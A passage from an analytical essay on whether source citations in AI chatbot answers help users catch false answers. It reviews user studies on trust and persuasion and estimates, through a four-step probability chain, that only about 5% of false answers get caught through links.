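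People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at an average of 3.78 on a five-point scale and that of wrong ones at 3.63. The indicators explained only about 0.2% of the variation in these ratings and 0.3% in trust. Source icons had the second-highest trust ratings, but these were clearly higher only than the ratings for a confidence percentage. Warren and colleagues do not report that any indicator widened the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers.

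Participants then learned whether the answer was correct and reported their trust again. The indicators no longer had a detectable effect, while correctness explained nearly half of the variation in trust. Trust fell most when a wrong answer came with a high confidence rating.

The results from before the reveal are the better guide to everyday use, because chatbot users seldom find out whether an answer is right. A voter given the wrong registration deadline may learn of the error only when the election office turns her away. After the reveal, the truth outweighed the screen's design, but this offers little reassurance, because a person who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an indicator.

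The small effects also support only limited conclusions. Participants could not open the source icons in the screenshot, so the experiment tested the appearance of sources but not their content. Participants also gave opinions about the chatbot without having to act on its answer, and they might have looked more closely if they had been about to take a drug.

### A sidebar that may have changed opinions

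Designers can keep sources in view so that people notice them, but this may also make the answer more persuasive. Before their study of essays and source layouts, He and Liu (2025) ran an experiment, reported in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, in which 394 Americans discussed a policy question with a chatbot and wrote at least 50 words about it. The topics were universal health care, editing human genes that children inherit, and stricter rules for social media. Participants rated their agreement before and after the task.

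He and Liu compared the four layouts from the later study with a version that showed no sources. The sidebar significantly increased agreement, by an estimated 1.89 log-odds (p < 0.05), but the collapsed list, hover cards and footer had no significant effect.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The sidebar's effect on agreement was one of dozens that He and Liu estimated, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance. The figure of 1.89 also applies only to a conversation with no citations, because the statistical model lets the effect change with each citation shown. In the published estimates, the effect shrinks by 0.06 per citation, to about 0.7 after 20 citations and to zero after just over 30. That decline was not statistically significant, so the size of the effect in a normal conversation is very uncertain.

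More agreement does not mean worse judgment here, because the question of universal health care has no correct answer that participants could have moved towards or away from. The result would be more worrying if a sidebar also increased agreement with a false claim, such as the rumour of 4,000 extra ballots in the fictional Alder County. The study by He and Liu did not test this. A follow-up could show the same sidebar beside true and false answers and measure whether people accepted more of both.

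### How many false answers a link catches

Suppose a chatbot gives a voter in Alder County the registration deadline from the last election. She will discover the mistake through a citation only if the answer has one, she opens it, the page gives the current date, and she notices that the two dates differ. The share of false answers that users catch this way is the product of four chances:

share caught = (citation shown) × (citation opened) × (page exposes the error) × (reader notices)

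Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the previous step, so the overall probability is their product. With plausible values, that is 0.95 × 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.048. About 48 of every 1,000 people who received a false answer would therefore catch it through a citation.

| Step | Value | Where the value comes from | Share caught if this step never failed |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| The answer shows a citation | 0.95 | Assumed, somewhat above measured rates | 5.0% |
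| The user opens it | 0.12 | Close to rates measured in small studies | 39.9% |
| The page exposes the error | 0.60 | Assumed | 8.0% |
| The reader notices | 0.70 | Assumed | 6.8% |

The first value is a little high, since about 91% of AI Overviews cited a source in Agnoli and colleagues' audit of health questions. The second value matches the share of ChatGPT's links that a dozen students clicked in an observed task. It is also close to the result from Ding and colleagues, whose participants checked a citation for 9.8% of answers. Browsing records suggest that people open citations less often in everyday use. If users opened a citation for 5% of answers, they would catch only 2% of the false ones.

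Nobody has measured the last two steps separately, but Kim and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check on the two combined. The assumed figures imply that 42% of people who open a citation below a false answer find the error (0.6 × 0.7). In the experiment, only 37% of those who opened a source answered correctly, and some of them would have done so anyway. If they would otherwise have been right as often as people who opened no source, about 17% of those who would have been wrong answered correctly because they opened one. Replacing 42% with 17% in the chain gives 2%.

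The same experiment also gives an estimate that does not depend on the chain. Sources raised the share of wrong answers that participants rejected from 19.5% to 27.4%, a gain of about eight points, averaged over answers with and without explanations. That is more than 5%, but participants opened sources about twice as often as the chain assumes, and part of the gain came from participants who opened none. The true share for an ordinary user is probably in the single digits.

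Users open only 12% of citations, so they would catch only 12% of false answers even if every answer had a citation, every cited page exposed the error and every reader noticed it. With the other steps unchanged, doubling the opening rate to 24% would double the share caught to almost 10%. No other step could be improved enough to do that. Better citations would still be worth having, but on these figures they would help users less than getting them to open the citations they already have.

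A company could focus on getting users to check citations for questions where a mistake would be harmful, for example by asking them to confirm a voting deadline on the linked page. If users opened half of the citations for such questions, they would catch about 20% of the false answers.

Another option is to show the relevant passage beside the answer so that users can check it without leaving the chat. Warren and colleagues interviewed only eight people before their survey, but those people liked this idea. The passage would need enough context to show, for example, that last year's deadline has changed. If the sidebar result holds up, this display could also make answers more convincing to people who don't check them.

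The chain leaves out the possibility that the mere presence of citations makes people accept false answers they would otherwise have doubted. If citations helped people catch 5% of false answers but led them to accept another 5%, the citations would do no good overall. Kim and colleagues found no such harm, since even people who ignored the sources rejected slightly more wrong answers than people who were given none. Li and Aral's results leave the possibility open, because a small increase in trust might or might not change what someone does.

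### What journalists, auditors and companies do with links

Defenders of citations can reply that journalists, researchers and company staff can follow the links too, and that an error one of them finds may be fixed for all users. NPR's reporters learned from ChatGPT's links that it was relying on the Kalamazoo Beacon, and both large audits of AI Overviews compared Google's statements with the pages it cited. Li and Aral also compared the vaccine answer with its cited page, and found that the answer gave a recommendation for ages 19 to 26, while the page recommended the booster for a much wider range of ages.

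If each reader has a 4.8% chance of catching a false deadline, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 readers will catch it is over 99%. Citations could therefore expose nearly every widespread error even if very few readers notice it. But the chances are not independent if the cited page contains the same mistake, because every reader who checks it will find that it confirms the answer. A reader who notices the error also has to report it, and the company has to act on the report. Even then, the fix may not reach other versions of the answer.

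A correction also comes too late for people who have already relied on the answer. An audit published a month later does not help a voter who read the wrong deadline the evening before registration closed.

Auditors can sometimes find mistakes without links. States United and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue compared chatbots' answers with official election rules, which doesn't require citations. Links are more useful for explaining a mistake, because they help show whether the search found a bad page or the model misread a good one. A company can record which pages its chatbot retrieved without showing them to users, but outside researchers usually can't see those records and must rely on the links users see.
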